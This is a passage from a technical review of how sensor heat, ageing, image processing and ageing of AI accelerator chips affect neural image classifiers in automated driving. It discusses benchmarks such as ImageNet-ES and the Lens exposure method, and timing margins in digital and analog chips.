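The studies of traffic signs and street scenes altered finished pictures, but a real sensor fault occurs before the ISP processes the image, and the ISP changes how the fault looks. For example, with the typical response curve used earlier, random noise of 0.005 on the raw scale becomes about 5 brightness levels out of 255 in a dark area with a raw value of 0.02, but less than 1 level in a mid-grey area with a raw value of 0.5. Adding equal noise everywhere in a finished picture would therefore make the shadows too clean or the bright areas too noisy.

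Atif and colleagues used speckle noise, which is normally proportional to each pixel's brightness and therefore strongest in bright areas. Noise from dark current is most visible in shadows, so their noise results are a poor guide to the effect of a hot sensor.

In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) started from raw sensor data and wrote their own ISP in software. It had three ways of filling in colours, two of sharpening and two of reducing noise, which made twelve versions. For each version, they trained a neural network on its pictures and tested it on pictures from all twelve. For comparison, they applied Common Corruptions, a widely used set of noises, blurs and other changes, to the finished pictures.

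| Task | Same ISP as in training | Average with altered ISP | Average with altered finished pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying blood cells (accuracy) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Outlining cars in drone pictures (overlap) | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Overlap is the area that the network's outline and the true outline share, divided by the total area they cover.

For blood cells, altering the finished pictures lowered accuracy more than 13 times as much as changing the ISP. The two tests involved different faults of different severity, because replacing one sharpening method with another is a mild change, while Oala and colleagues chose a medium strength for the corruptions. The ratio therefore does not measure how much altering finished pictures exaggerates the effect of a given fault, and they acknowledge that a direct comparison is impossible. A fair test would inject the same fault, such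 as a known amount of dark current, before the ISP in one set of pictures and after it in another.

They ranked the twelve training versions by how well the resulting networks did on average, once in the ISP test and once in the corruption test. The top three in each test had no version in common for blood cells and one in common for cars. An engineer who relied on altered finished pictures could therefore choose the wrong network.

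Oala and colleagues also made their ISP differentiable, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change in any setting would affect the network's error. They used this to search for harmful settings that hardly change the picture. The search minimises

λ × (change in the picture)² − (network's error)

where a larger weight λ keeps the altered picture closer to the original. For blood cells, the most dangerous settings were those for noise reduction and *black level*, the constant that the ISP subtracts so that black areas read zero. At one value of λ, changes to the blur setting altered the picture almost twice as much as changes to black level, but lowered accuracy by about a third less.

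The black-level result is relevant to heat because a hot camera that subtracts too little of its dark signal produces the same error. But the networks analysed microscope and drone pictures, and the software did not model the sensor's gain or dark current. Engineers would have to repeat the search with road scenes and add a sensor model in front of the ISP.

### Component scores and driving results

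*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) collected 38 types of image alteration from earlier research and kept 32 that still gave valid driving pictures. It tested two neural systems. SegFormer labels every pixel of a street scene, for instance as road or vehicle, and was scored on how much its labels overlapped with the correct ones. DAVE-2 controls steering and speed directly from a road picture. It drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, on ten roads, with each alteration applied at five strengths.

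| Alteration | SegFormer overlap | Trips completed, Udacity | Trips completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Photon-type (Poisson) noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| White balance | 0.66 | 94% | 92% |
| Loss of colour | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| Higher colour saturation | 0.65 | 68% | 46% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |

Impulse noise badly damaged the pixel labels but hardly affected the driving. Losing colour left the labels intact but caused a third of the trips in Udacity to fail. One possible reason is that a driving system can correct itself. If noise makes it steer slightly left in one frame and right in the next, the errors largely cancel, whereas a small but constant error eventually takes the car off the road.

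The comparison does not prove this, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different tasks and training pictures. To isolate the effect of driving, testers would need to measure one network's errors on recorded pictures and then let the same network drive. The two simulators also give very different results for snow and saturation, so a result from one simulator may not hold even in another. Still, a good score on stored pictures is not enough evidence that a car will drive safely.

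The share of completed trips can also hide a change in behaviour. With Poisson noise, DAVE-2 still completed every trip in Udacity, but it took about half the usual time (50 seconds instead of 97), and the car's position in the lane varied more than three times as much.

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe the white-balance alteration as adjusting the colours so that white areas look white, which sounds more like a correction than an error. The white-balance row therefore does not show that an orange cast would be harmless.

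They then trained both systems further on altered pictures and tested them in simulated weather left out of the training. SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. DAVE-2 completed 78% of trips in rain, up from 42%, but its steering became less smooth in most conditions. The extra training also included new scenes and roads, and both systems improved in normal weather. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the alterations, because they did not train a comparison system on unaltered pictures of the same new scenes.

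### What a severity level means

Lambertenghi and colleagues set the strength of each image alteration by eye. They increased it until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. Level 3 noise and level 3 snow therefore share no physical measure. The levels are useful for comparing two networks under the same alteration, but they don't show which condition is more dangerous on the road.

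In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) searched for the strength at which simulated weather or lighting effects first changed a detector's output, rather than testing fixed levels. They increased the effects from 0 to 100% in steps of 2.5%. The average strength at which the output first changed, over 100 pictures and seven conditions, was 71.9% for the neural detector Faster R-CNN and 43.5% for the newer YOLOv11s.

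Faster R-CNN failed at an average fog strength of about 70%, which Pettersen and Zhu suggest as a safety limit. That limit would be too lenient, because the average can be 70% even if the detector fails at 40% on half the pictures and at 100% on the other half. The lowest strengths at which it fails are more useful for setting a limit. Pettersen and Zhu also say that testers must first calibrate the scale against real measurements, for example by converting fog strength into visibility.

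For camera faults, the equivalent is a temperature or an age. Suppose a benchmark adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 brightness levels out of 255. At night, with the high gain of the earlier example pixel, one level equals 2.5 electrons, so the noise in a black area is 12.5 electrons. Subtracting the read noise in quadrature leaves the noise from about 147 dark electrons, which the pixel collects at 99 °C if dark current doubles every 7 °C. The temperature is 78 °C if dark current doubles every 5 °C, and 130 °C if it doubles every 10 °C.

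In daylight, one brightness level stands for 20 electrons, and the same noise would require about 10,000 dark electrons. But the whole brightness scale covers only 5,100 electrons, so the picture would turn white before the noise became that strong. A noise level that is realistic for a hot camera at night is therefore impossible for the same camera by day.

The mismatch is even larger for ageing. In their driving test, Ceccarelli and Secci injected 200 dead pixels into a 384 × 160 image, or 0.33% of its pixels. A 2-megapixel sensor that gains about one hot pixel a year, the rate estimated earlier, would take more than 6,000 years to reach that share. They regard the driving network as robust to this fault, which is reassuring about ordinary ageing, but they injected black pixels, and most pixels damaged by ageing are too bright.

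Engineers can link a noise level to a temperature by matching its noise to covered-lens pictures taken at that temperature. They also need these pictures to check a circuit model. They need to do the matching separately for each gain setting and compare the pattern of the noise as well as its strength. If no level matches, they should inject the recorded noise into raw data instead.

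## Measuring accuracy with real cameras

Engineers can avoid relying on a sensor model by taking the test pictures with a real camera in the condition of interest. So far, researchers have done this only in part. Sensor engineers have measured noise and colour in heated cameras without running a classifier, and computer-vision researchers have run neural classifiers on photographs taken with unheated cameras at many settings.

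### Heated sensors

Kodukula and colleagues heated a commercial image sensor, ON Semiconductor's 3-megapixel AR0330, with a heat gun and took raw pictures in a dark room while a thermal camera recorded the temperature. Like many commercial sensors, the AR0330 corrects some noise on the chip. This correction kept noise low up to a threshold temperature, above which noise rose quickly. The threshold depended on exposure time and gain, and was as low as 52 °C with the long exposure and high gain used in dim light. Heat also made pictures taken in daylight brighter and grainier, as the pixel model predicts.

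Such a threshold affects the choice of test temperatures. Testing only at −40, 25 and 105 °C would show that results are worse at the hot end, but not whether they start to worsen at 50 °C or at 100 °C. It would be better to measure noise at closely spaced temperatures for each gain setting, then test the classifier on both sides of the threshold.

Oh and colleagues also measured how heat affects noise in their automotive sensor. Its pixels hold surplus charge from bright light in a storage node, so one exposure can cover both dark and bright areas. The signal-to-noise ratio dips at the brightness where the camera switches from the photodiode's reading to the node's. The table gives the lowest ratio at this switch for a 16.6-millisecond exposure, counting both fixed speckle and random noise.

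| Temperature | Lowest signal-to-noise ratio | As a plain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 32 dB | 40 |
| 60 °C | 31 dB | 35 |
| 80 °C | 29 dB | 28 |
| 100 °C | 25 dB | 18 |

The dip can fall in a fairly bright part of the picture. In one sample scene, a low ratio at the switch spoiled the white panel of a clock. With this type of sensor, heat therefore degrades some bright areas as well as the shadows. The simple pixel model does not predict the damage to bright areas.

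Oh and colleagues changed the manufacturing process and cut the node's dark current and speckle about 28-fold at 80 °C. If that dark current doubles every 7 °C, this is equivalent to cooling the node by 34 °C. Testing an older version of a sensor may therefore greatly overstate the effect of heat on a newer one. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* also reports a minimum above 25 dB at high temperature, for a sensor with smaller pixels.

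Heat changed colour only slightly. When Oh and colleagues photographed a standard chart of coloured patches, the colour error rose from 10.2 at room temperature to 11.2 at 120 °C, on a scale where people can barely see a difference of 1. They expect white balance to remove the tint, which is plausible because an ISP can easily rescale each colour channel by the few per cent needed. A white-balance error of 20%, as in the earlier example, would be a far more severe test. Sensitivity to near-infrared light changed much more, rising by 46% at a wavelength of 940 nanometres. This could matter for cameras that work with infrared lamps.

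Car makers can also pay for such measurements. DXOMARK's *Automotive Report Sample* (2024) describes noise tests of an automotive camera in a thermal chamber. The tests include maps of how noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, which engineers could use to check simulated noise.

### Correcting the dark signal on the chip

Some sensors subtract the dark signal before the picture leaves the chip. One automotive design from 2025 keeps the black level stable up to a silicon temperature of 120 °C at an 11-millisecond exposure. Abarca and Theuwissen built temperature sensors into the pixel array of their test chip. They used the readings to calculate an artificial dark frame for the current temperature and subtracted it from the picture. Recording a real dark frame would require covering the camera's lens, which is not possible while the car is driving, so a calculated frame is a practical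 substitute.

Even with a stable black level, noise can be considerable. If dark current doubles every 7 °C, the example pixel from earlier sections collects about 670 dark electrons in 11 milliseconds at 120 °C. A perfect correction subtracts all 670, but their random variation of about 26 electrons remains. For a signal of 100 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3.6, compared with 9.6 at 25 °C, so engineers still need to test the hot corner.

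An error in the temperature reading can also create a new fault. Suppose the same pixel is at 95 °C, where it collects 102 dark electrons in 20 milliseconds. If the temperature sensor reads 88 °C, the chip subtracts only 51, and dark areas stay too bright. If it reads 102 °C, the chip subtracts 204, and a real signal of 100 electrons disappears. A high reading is more dangerous because it can erase a dimly lit pedestrian, while a low one mainly reduces contrast. A thorough test would run the hot corner with the correction working, then again with the temperature reading several degrees off in each direction.

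### ImageNet-ES

Testing a classifier at many camera settings requires many photographs of known objects at each setting. Researchers can produce these cheaply by *recapture*, which means photographing labelled pictures on a screen or in print. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used recapture to create ImageNet-ES, a collection of 202,000 photographs. They displayed 2,000 everyday pictures from 200 classes on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with two ceiling lamps either on or off.

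Under each lighting condition, they photographed each picture in the test half of the collection five times with auto exposure and 27 times with manual settings. The manual settings combined three levels each of ISO (250 to 16,000), shutter time (1/1000 to 1/4 second) and aperture (f/5 to f/16). They then ran 11 neural classifiers on the photographs. The table shows the accuracy of four of them.

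| Network | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

With the best setting, accuracy came close to that on the original pictures, so photographing a screen does not in itself ruin a picture. But the low scores for auto exposure are suspicious, because the average over all the manual settings was higher for eight of the eleven networks. Many of the manual photographs are far too dark or too bright, since brightness varies by a factor of about 160,000 between the darkest and brightest settings. The camera's automatic system may have set the exposure badly for a bright screen in a dark room.

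The worst manual settings are also of little relevance to cars. ResNet-50 scored only 4.5% at the five worst with the lamps on, but a camera with working auto exposure would be unlikely to use them. Auto exposure did have the advantage of consistency. Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points with auto exposure, and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed setting.

ImageNet-ES can also be used to check whether improvements measured with software fault injection also appear on real photographs. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and tested it on ImageNet-ES and on Common Corruptions, the set of digital alterations described earlier. Adding two advanced kinds of digital alteration to the training raised accuracy on Common Corruptions from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered it on the real photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison,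 replacing half of the training pictures with recaptured ones raised accuracy on the real photographs from 49.6% to 55.8%. A manufacturer that tested only on digitally altered pictures could therefore believe that its training had made the classifier more robust when accuracy with a real camera had not improved.

### Choosing the exposure by the classifier's confidence

Most objects on the road reflect light rather than emitting it as a screen does. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) therefore photographed prints of 1,000 pictures under six lighting conditions, with the same camera settings as before. Their collection, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 photographs. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) compares the two collections and describes the prints as a more realistic test under room lighting.

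They used both collections to test Lens, a method that chooses the camera setting to suit the classifier. The camera photographs a scene with several settings, the classifier processes all the photographs, and Lens keeps the one with the highest confidence. Confidence here means the largest of the class probabilities:

confidence = max over classes c of [exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)]

where z_c is the network's raw score for class c and the sum runs over all classes. The method needs no labels or retraining, but it relies on confident answers being right. Suppose three photographs of a lorry give "lorry" with 60% confidence, "lorry" with 70% and "bus" with 90%. Lens keeps the third photograph and gets the answer wrong. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident networks are a weakness of the method.

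The table gives average accuracy over 12 networks.

| Choice of setting | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Best single setting for all pictures, found with hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture and network, found with hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both collections. On the prints, however, it beat a single fixed setting by only 1.5 points. Most of its advantage there seems to come from the weakness of auto exposure rather than from adapting to each scene.

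Lens also takes time, because the camera has to photograph each scene repeatedly. Going through all 27 settings takes 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Using only the 18 fastest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds, or about 2 metres. With these settings, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy did not fall on the screen photographs, but it fell from 39.6% to 31.4% on the prints, perhaps because dimly lit prints need the slow shutter speeds that the faster version leaves out.

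### Repeating the experiment

Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, checked whether Lens would keep its advantage in a different laboratory. They picked 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random, printed them and photographed them with another camera under five light levels. They tried two print sizes, each with a wide and a zoomed-in view. A typical picture was about 2 centimetres wide on the page at the small size and 13 centimetres at the large size. They used the same 27 manual settings as Baek and colleagues, and 12 network configurations.

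| Set-up | Size of one example picture, in pixels | Auto exposure | Lens | Best choice with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark, same 20 pictures | 278 × 208 | 28.43% | 49.03% | 74.58% |
| Small print, wide view | 310 × 235 | 53.89% | 52.33% | 79.17% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 840 × 635 | 60.94% | 59.50% | 81.33% |
| Large print, wide view | 1,925 × 1,435 | 86.31% | 85.08% | 94.67% |
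| Large print, zoomed in | 5,185 × 3,855 | 87.61% | 87.00% | 95.75% |

Auto exposure scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than Lens in all four new set-ups, but with only 20 pictures, these leads are best treated as ties. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the disappearance of Lens's 20-point lead. The 20 pictures were not unusual, because Lens had a similar lead on the full collection.

The effect of Lens varied between networks, which the averages don't show. In all four set-ups, Lens improved the small network EfficientNet-B0, by 2 to 9 points, and made the very large DINOv2-g worse, by 4 to 5 points. Cars often have limited computing power, so the result for small networks may be more relevant, but it needs to be confirmed with a larger sample.

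Print size affected accuracy far more than the exposure method did. With the wide view, enlarging the print raised accuracy with auto exposure by 32 points. Comparing a hot camera with a cool one in this way therefore requires identical prints, distance and zoom, because a small change in the set-up could outweigh the effect of heat.

Yuan and colleagues could not determine why the original benchmark was so hard for auto exposure. They suggest that the prints were poorer, the lighting or camera was different, or the camera set its exposure for the white page around the picture, making the picture too dark. The last explanation is plausible but incomplete, because their own small prints also sat on a large white page and auto exposure did much better on them. They did not have the original printing files or uncropped photographs, which might settle the question.

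They also photographed real objects (scale replicas of a dog, a frog and two cars) lit from different directions. Auto exposure scored 62.50% and Lens 51.39%. With four objects and three lighting conditions, each network was tested on only 12 cases, so the difference is little more than one case per network.

Yuan and colleagues see much room for better exposure control, since the best setting in hindsight beat auto exposure by 8 to 25 points on their prints and by 35 points on the real objects. These gaps overstate the room for improvement, because the hindsight score counts a picture as correct if any setting gives the right answer, even by luck. A program guessing at random among 200 classes would score 0.5% with one attempt, but 13% with the best of 27. The real objects were photographed at 288 settings, and the networks, which had 1,000 classes, could name any of 118 breeds for a dog,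 any of 12 types for a car or any of 3 frogs for a frog. Random guessing would then score about 88% with hindsight, which makes the reported 97.92% almost uninformative. Real networks do not guess independently for each photograph, so luck probably contributes less than this, but the scores don't show how much of the gap a practical method could close.

### Cameras that monitor their own condition

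A camera can also measure its picture quality while the car is driving. *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wischow, Gallego and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system. Before the drive, engineers add known amounts of blur and noise to labelled pictures, run an object detector on them and record its average precision for each combination of blur and noise. On the road, learned estimators measure the blur and noise in each new picture. The system then looks up the expected precision and adjusts the camera's settings if others would give higher precision.

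The adjustment trades blur against noise. Dividing the exposure time by a factor α also divides the length of motion blur by α, and the camera multiplies the gain by α to keep the picture equally bright. The system looks for

best α = the value that maximises precision(α × noise, blur / α)

Wischow and colleagues ran it in real time on a ground vehicle with the neural detectors YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors were much more sensitive to motion blur than to noise. In one example, the vehicle failed to detect blurred cars. A shorter exposure with higher gain improved detection but added slightly more noise.

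In their formula, noise grows in proportion to α, which they describe as the worst case. For the example pixel at 95 °C with a 100-electron signal, halving the exposure and doubling the gain would increase the noise by a factor of only about 1.45, because a shorter exposure also collects fewer dark electrons. A system using a factor of 2 would keep the exposure longer than necessary. The 5-level brightness steps in their performance curves are also coarse for monitoring heat, because at night the example pixel's noise reaches 5 levels only at about 99 °C.

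A noise estimate alone is not enough to distinguish a hot sensor from a cool one at high gain. The camera would also have to compare the estimate with the noise expected at its current gain and temperature. Strong noise also interferes with estimating blur, so Wischow and colleagues added a processing step to make blur estimates usable again. Their system ignores faults that do not change over time, on the grounds that calibration usually removes them, so it could miss defective pixels that have accumulated since the last calibration.

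A car might also be able to detect heat-induced loss of focus by checking its camera's geometric calibration, if calibration and sharpness change together. *Correlating Intrinsic Parameters and Sharpness for Condition Monitoring of Automotive Imaging Sensors* (2022) describes a test of whether they do, using a time-of-flight camera (which measures distance with reflected light) at several operating temperatures.

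### Cameras that have aged in use

None of these studies measured a neural classifier's accuracy with cameras that had aged for years, and it is uncertain whether anyone has published such a test. Car makers could collect the evidence by recording noise, gain and temperature throughout the life of a fleet. They could also remove cameras from old cars and photograph the same printed signs with an old and a new camera of the same model.

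Ageing a camera artificially is faster but can give misleading results. *High-Temperature Annealing of Random Telegraph Noise in a Stacked CMOS Image Sensor* (2026), from the chip maker TSMC, examines how a sensor recovers from this noise when heated. The noise makes a pixel's reading jump between levels because a flaw in a transistor, which electrical stress can create, traps and releases electrons. Baking a camera in an oven to age it could therefore repair one kind of damage while causing another.

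## Testing the chip that runs the network

A classifier can receive a perfect image and still misclassify it, because heat and ageing also change the chip that runs the network. The chip can produce a wrong label, the right label too late, or no label because the program has crashed. Suppose that out of 1,000 frames, 10 get no label, 100 get a late label, and 45 of the remaining 890 get a wrong label. Accuracy is about 95% if only the labels that arrive in time are counted, but the car has a correct and timely label for only 84.5% of its frames.

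### From a worn transistor to a wrong label

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, exceeds a threshold. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways that ageing raises this threshold. While a transistor is on, charge gets trapped in the thin insulator at its gate, and some of it escapes when the transistor turns off. Each time the transistor switches, a few fast-moving charges also enter the insulator and damage it permanently. Heat accelerates both processes.

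A higher threshold leaves less voltage to drive current through the transistor, so it switches more slowly. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, use this approximation:

delay ∝ 1 / [μ × (supply voltage − threshold voltage)]

Here μ is the mobility of the charges, which also falls with age. If the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.35 volts and μ stays the same, the delay grows by 11% with a 0.8-volt supply and by 20% with a 0.6-volt supply. The same wear therefore slows a chip more when it lowers its voltage to save power.

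A clock divides the chip's work into steps. At each tick, storage cells record the results of the circuits that feed them. If ageing has slowed a circuit so much that its result arrives after the tick, the cell stores an old or unfinished value, and the chip keeps running without warning.

The resulting errors tend to be large because a multiplier's highest bits, which depend on carries from the lower ones, usually arrive last. Sarmadi and colleagues' circuit uses 16-bit numbers with 10 bits before the binary point, so a wrong top bit turns 1 into −511. A neuron adds up many products, and one wrong product can outweigh all the correct ones. The next layer then uses the wrong sum, and the wrong class may get the highest final score.

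Very few hardware errors are enough to make an image classifier much less accurate. Salamin, Zervakis and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware Quantization for Anti-Aging NPUs*, simulated an 8-bit multiplier running at the highest speed it could reach when new. After the transistors' threshold voltage had risen by 20 millivolts, which may take one to two years, about one multiplication in 1,000 had an error in its top two bits. They then flipped such bits at random in three neural image classifiers, and a flip rate of about one in 2,000 made accuracy unacceptable. Ramadan, Shomron and Gabbay (2025), in *The Effect of Asymmetric Transistor Aging on Systolic Arrays*, simulated the grids of multipliers common in AI chips. Temporary faults in fewer than 1% of events lowered the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-18 by 32 to 50%.

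These results come from simulations, but real chips also make silent errors. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report that defective data-centre chips escape factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. The paper does not focus on old chips in cars.

### The timing margin

Designers prevent timing errors by making each clock cycle longer than a new chip needs. The extra time is the *timing margin*, or guardband:

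clock period = delay of the slowest path when new + margin

Salamin and colleagues calculated that ten years of ageing slows the slowest path by 23%. A chip that could run at 1,000 MHz when new would therefore have to run at 813 MHz from its first day.

While the voltage margin is large enough, neither heat nor age should affect the arithmetic. *On the Impact of Device-Level Techniques on Energy-Efficiency of Neural Network Accelerators* (2021) reports no relation between temperature and accuracy on a graphics processor whose voltage was still within its margin. Once the margin is gone, heat can improve accuracy. *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs* (2020) reports that, at voltages low enough to cause errors, a neural image classifier became more accurate as the three reprogrammable digital chips it was tested on warmed from 34 to 52 °C, because heat speeds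 up such circuits at low voltage. The worst conditions for a digital chip may therefore combine age, low voltage and cold, although camera noise is worst in heat.

A margin can also fail if designers assume that the whole chip is the same temperature. Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay (2026), in *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients*, simulated ageing in a circuit with one part at 125 °C and another at 110 °C. When the hotter part sent the data, the signal arrived up to 41.5 picoseconds late, about 4% of a clock cycle, which a slower clock fixes. When the hotter part received the data, the signal arrived up to 4 picoseconds too early, before the receiving cell had safely stored the previous value, and slowing the clock does not fix this.

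The simulated circuit had no timing slack even when new, so uneven ageing was bound to cause some timing violations. The result is still a reason for caution with devices aged in an oven, because an oven heats the whole chip evenly and does not reproduce uneven wear.

### Ageing a complete network

Most earlier work on ageing examined single multipliers or adders. Sarmadi and colleagues simulated a complete neural network as a 14-nanometre circuit of 1.3 million logic cells. The network had four layers with 80 neurons in total and classified handwritten digits. They tested it on 500 images.

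They measured wear by duty cycle, the share of time the transistors spend under stress, from 0% for a new circuit to 100% for the worst case. These percentages don't convert directly into years, because the transistors' threshold voltage doesn't rise in proportion to either duty cycle or time. Over about ten years, it rises by nearly 50 millivolts.

They also studied *short-term ageing*, in which a chip accumulates wear at a high voltage and then switches to a lower one, where the same wear causes a longer delay. This can produce errors within hours. The 0.6-volt rows in the table show the effect of the lower voltage.

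| Supply | Clock period | Margin | Training | Effect of wear on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 V | 0.185 ns | none | ordinary | down 30% at 30% wear, up to 70% at 35% |
| 0.8 V | 0.190 ns | 2.7% | ordinary | stable almost to the end of life |
| 0.8 V | 0.187 ns | 1.1% | with noise | largely recovered up to almost 50% wear |
| 0.6 V | 0.305 ns | none | ordinary | down 55% at 20% wear |
| 0.6 V | 0.315 ns | 3.3% | ordinary | stable for longer, then falls |
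| 0.6 V | 0.313 ns | 2.6% | with noise | much of the loss recovered |

Accuracy fell suddenly because errors accumulated from layer to layer. Tests on a few lightly worn devices could therefore fail to show that accuracy was about to collapse.

To make the network more tolerant of wear, Sarmadi and colleagues compared each neuron's output in the worn and new circuits, then retrained the network with random noise that had the same average and spread as the differences. At 0.8 volts and 45% wear, with no timing margin, this raised accuracy by around 52%. A second method, adding noise to the training updates, helped in some cases but lowered accuracy when wear was light. Combining the two methods did not work.

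The margin of 2.7% is far smaller than Salamin and colleagues' 23%, but the two were calculated differently. Salamin and colleagues assumed that every transistor had aged as much as possible and looked for the slowest path through the circuit, whereas Sarmadi and colleagues counted errors on actual images, which may rarely use that path. Sarmadi and colleagues' circuit is also unusual, with a clock nearly nine times as fast as that of the AI accelerator that Xie and colleagues simulated. Applying the smaller margin to a car's chip would be unwise without a similar simulation of that chip.

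### Lower precision or higher voltage

A method published by Salamin and colleagues in 2021 removes the margin and prevents timing errors by using shorter numbers as the chip ages. Shorter numbers need shorter chains of carries, so the multiplier finishes sooner. The chip starts with 8 bits for the weights and the activations (the values that pass between layers) and uses fewer as it slows down. The table shows how much accuracy ten ImageNet classifiers lose.

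| Rise in threshold | Bits for activations / weights | Average loss | Loss for SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mV | 6 / 8 | 0.24% | 0.55% |
| 20 mV | 6 / 6 | 0.45% | 1.51% |
| 30 mV | 5 / 7 | 1.11% | 3.61% |
| 40 mV | 6 / 4 | 1.80% | 6.03% |
| 50 mV (ten years) | 5 / 4 | 2.96% | 7.83% |

The chip runs 23% faster throughout its life, but the average accuracy loss reaches 3% after ten years. Keeping a 9% margin reduces the ten-year loss to 1.11%, which may be a better trade-off for a car. The loss is much larger than average for SqueezeNet, a compact network that tolerates little reduction in precision. Developers may prefer such networks where computing power is limited.

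The reported accuracy losses are probably slightly too low, because Salamin and colleagues chose the best of five rounding methods for each network by its accuracy on the test images. They also measured accuracy in ordinary software and relied on a timing simulation to show that an aged chip would make no errors. Avoiding timing errors makes testing much easier than it is with Sarmadi and colleagues' method, which leaves them in place. However, the car would run several versions of its classifier over its life. Engineers would need to test each version on images from hot and badly set cameras, because rounding could also change how a network responds to noise.

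Another option is to raise the supply voltage as the chip slows down. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, the voltage rose from 0.90 to 1.02 volts over ten years, and the higher voltage accelerated ageing. They therefore let the chip make some errors before raising the voltage. With a language model, this cut average power by 14% with an accuracy loss of at most 0.5%. They cite earlier work in which image classifiers tolerated about one wrong bit in 10,000. They assumed an ambient temperature of 25 °C, so the voltages and savings may not apply to a hot car.

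### Analog chips

Some experimental chips save energy by calculating with electric charge instead of digital numbers. On BrainScaleS-2, an analog research chip, each weight sets the strength of a current and each input sets how long it flows, so the resulting charge represents the weight multiplied by the input. A circuit called a neuron adds up the charges from many inputs, and a converter turns the total into a number.

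Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, heated one of these chips from 40 to 90 °C with a heat gun and compared its results with exact calculations:

error = chip's output − gain × exact output

As the chip warmed, its gain (the typical ratio of its output to the exact output) fell. Random noise also fell, but by less than the signal, so relative noise increased slightly. The average error of individual neurons also drifted, by different amounts and in different directions, and this drift caused most of the drop in performance.

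For example, if the two highest class scores are 50 and 45, a 10% loss of gain in both changes them to 45 and 40.5, and the label stays the same. If the first neuron instead drifts down by 4 and the second up by 4, the scores become 46 and 49, and the label changes.

Summ and colleagues then tested a three-layer network that recognised ten spoken words. They calibrated the chip at 40, 60 or 80 °C, adjusting its currents so that all neurons responded alike. Networks trained in software were most accurate near the calibration temperature. Adding noise during training helped considerably, and varying its strength helped a little more.

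Training with the real chip in the loop generally gave the best results. The chip performed the network's calculations, and a computer adjusted the weights to suit the chip's errors. This training took place at 40 °C with each of the three calibrations. Networks trained with the 60 or 80 °C calibration tended to be more accurate below their calibration temperature, and their accuracy fell quickly above it. Using the 80 °C calibration in operation kept accuracy high across the whole range, especially for the network trained with the 60 °C calibration. Calibrating near the hot end of the expected range therefore seems sensible, although the evidence comes from one chip and one speech task.

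These results do not carry over directly to the digital chips in cars. A digital circuit treats every voltage near the supply level as 1 and every voltage near zero as 0, which removes small drifts at each step. Its accuracy stays constant until signals start to arrive too late for the clock, and can then fall sharply. An analog chip makes small errors at every temperature, and these change gradually, so engineers can reasonably estimate its accuracy at 70 °C from tests at 60 and 80 °C. Near a digital chip's timing limit, such an estimate could be badly wrong. Recalibrating currents, a remedy for analog chips, does not fix late signals in digital ones. Analog chips that store weights in memory devices also vary from one device to the next, so engineers need to search for the worst one.

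### Late answers

A hot processor can slow its clock to prevent damage, which is called *throttling*. Its calculations remain correct but take longer. In a note on one of its automotive processors, Texas Instruments (2025) describes a series of temperature limits at which the system can slow the processor, speed up a fan or, as a last resort, shut down.

Throttling can take a long time to appear. In *ThermE*, Lu, Wang and Liu (2026) ran a language model on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact NVIDIA computer, in a chamber at 48 °C. The graphics processor first slowed after 22 minutes, at 98.56 °C, and only by 6.7%. But between 45 and 150 minutes, the wait for the first word of an answer was 2.43 times its normal length, and the processor's clock speed did not recover until they restarted the computer. A ten-minute test would have missed the problem, although the delays would be different for an image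 classifier.

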